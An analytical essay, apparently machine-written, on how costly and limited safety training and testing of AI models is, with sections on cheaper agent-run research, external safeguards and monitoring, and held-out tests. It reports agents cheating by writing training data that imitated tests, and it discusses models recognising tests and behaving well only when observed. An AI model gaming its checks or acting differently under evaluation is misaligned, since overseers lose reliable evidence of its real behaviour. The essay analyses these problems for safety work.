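An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing for training and tests, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Published safety and preference training for open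 models uses hundreds or thousands of times as much data, but that training aims to do more than fix ten failures.

Cheaper research can reduce the coverage cost if it finds methods that transfer better. If it only makes examples cheaper, the benefit depends on the tail. Suppose the price of an example fell 37.5-fold, as the hourly rate did. In the 1/i² model with random examples, the same budget would reduce the failure rate only about sixfold, the square root of 37.5. A developer who could list the most common kinds would get the full 37.5-fold reduction.

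Agents are also limited to optimising what someone has learned to measure, so a rare failure that no test contains would not affect an agent's score. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of agent runs in which they detected cheating, such as writing training data that imitated a test.

### Safeguards outside the model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes combining training, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block outputs, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees use the model and another before its release. The first review tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before release, outside testers also examine the protections against misuse.

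Much of this is meant to contain capable agents, not to stop users from getting harmful answers. But the same principle applies to refusal, where a second safeguard lets the first one fail more often. Suppose the required failure rate is one in a million and a filter misses 1% of the model's failures. The model can then fail as often as one time in 10,000. In the 1/i² model without transfer, that reduces the number of random examples needed from 480 billion to 48 million.

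How much a filter reduces the training needed depends on how well it handles the particular requests the model fails on. If both safeguards tend to fail on the same strange requests, the filter might miss 1% of ordinary harmful answers but half of the harmful answers to those requests. The model would then need a failure rate of two in a million, which would take 120 billion examples. Filters therefore reduce training the most when they fail for different reasons than the model does, for example because they check the answer while the model judges the request.

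These protections also have drawbacks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back some models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company's expanded monitoring added substantial computing overhead.

### When training cases stop being tests

The most obvious way to make a model safe in important situations is to train it on them. For an agent, these might include chances to escape human control or gain a great deal of power. A model trained only on everyday conversations would have to generalise to situations very different from its training data, and small additions to that data might reduce the difference.

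But once developers train a model on a case, they can no longer use that case to test transfer. If the model behaves well in that situation, they cannot tell whether it learned the general lesson or only how to handle that situation. They could keep some cases back, but a test also becomes less reliable when they use it to choose between models. Chen and colleagues used results on the unseen test to choose which methods to test further, so they relied for their final check on the simulated conversations, which had played no part in that choice. Choosing the top scorer can greatly exaggerate its quality. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of about 3 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was.

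Replacing tests increases the number of rare cases developers need. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases not used in training, with no failures. If the model fails on one and its developers train on it, they need a new set to check whether the training fixed the problem. The new cases must differ in kind from the old ones to show that the model didn't just memorize the answers.

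A model may also learn to recognise tests. Developers can write only so many dramatic scenarios, and if these resemble each other, the model may learn that an escape opportunity means the situation is artificial. Some observers think this happened when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, although the model could also have learned about these tests from its pretraining text. Suppose a model would fail in 5% of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it notices a test. If it notices nine tests in ten, it will fail only 0.5% of the tests.

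One response is to vary the setting, length and style of the training cases, as well as the decisions they contain, so that the model cannot tell them from ordinary work. This takes many examples because each kind of variation multiplies the number of possible cases. If cases differ along 100 independent dimensions, widening the range of each by 10% makes the space about 14,000 times larger, so the same number of examples covers it far more thinly. A model that learns the general principle does not need examples from throughout that space, but its developers would still need new and convincing cases to test whether it had learned the principle.

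Leaving the most important situations out of training would keep the tests valid, but the model would then face those situations without relevant practice. One compromise is to train on some families of high-stakes cases and withhold others from both training and the people and agents who choose the training method. The withheld families would be most useful if they came from records of real use, because a model is less likely to identify an ordinary-looking task as a test.
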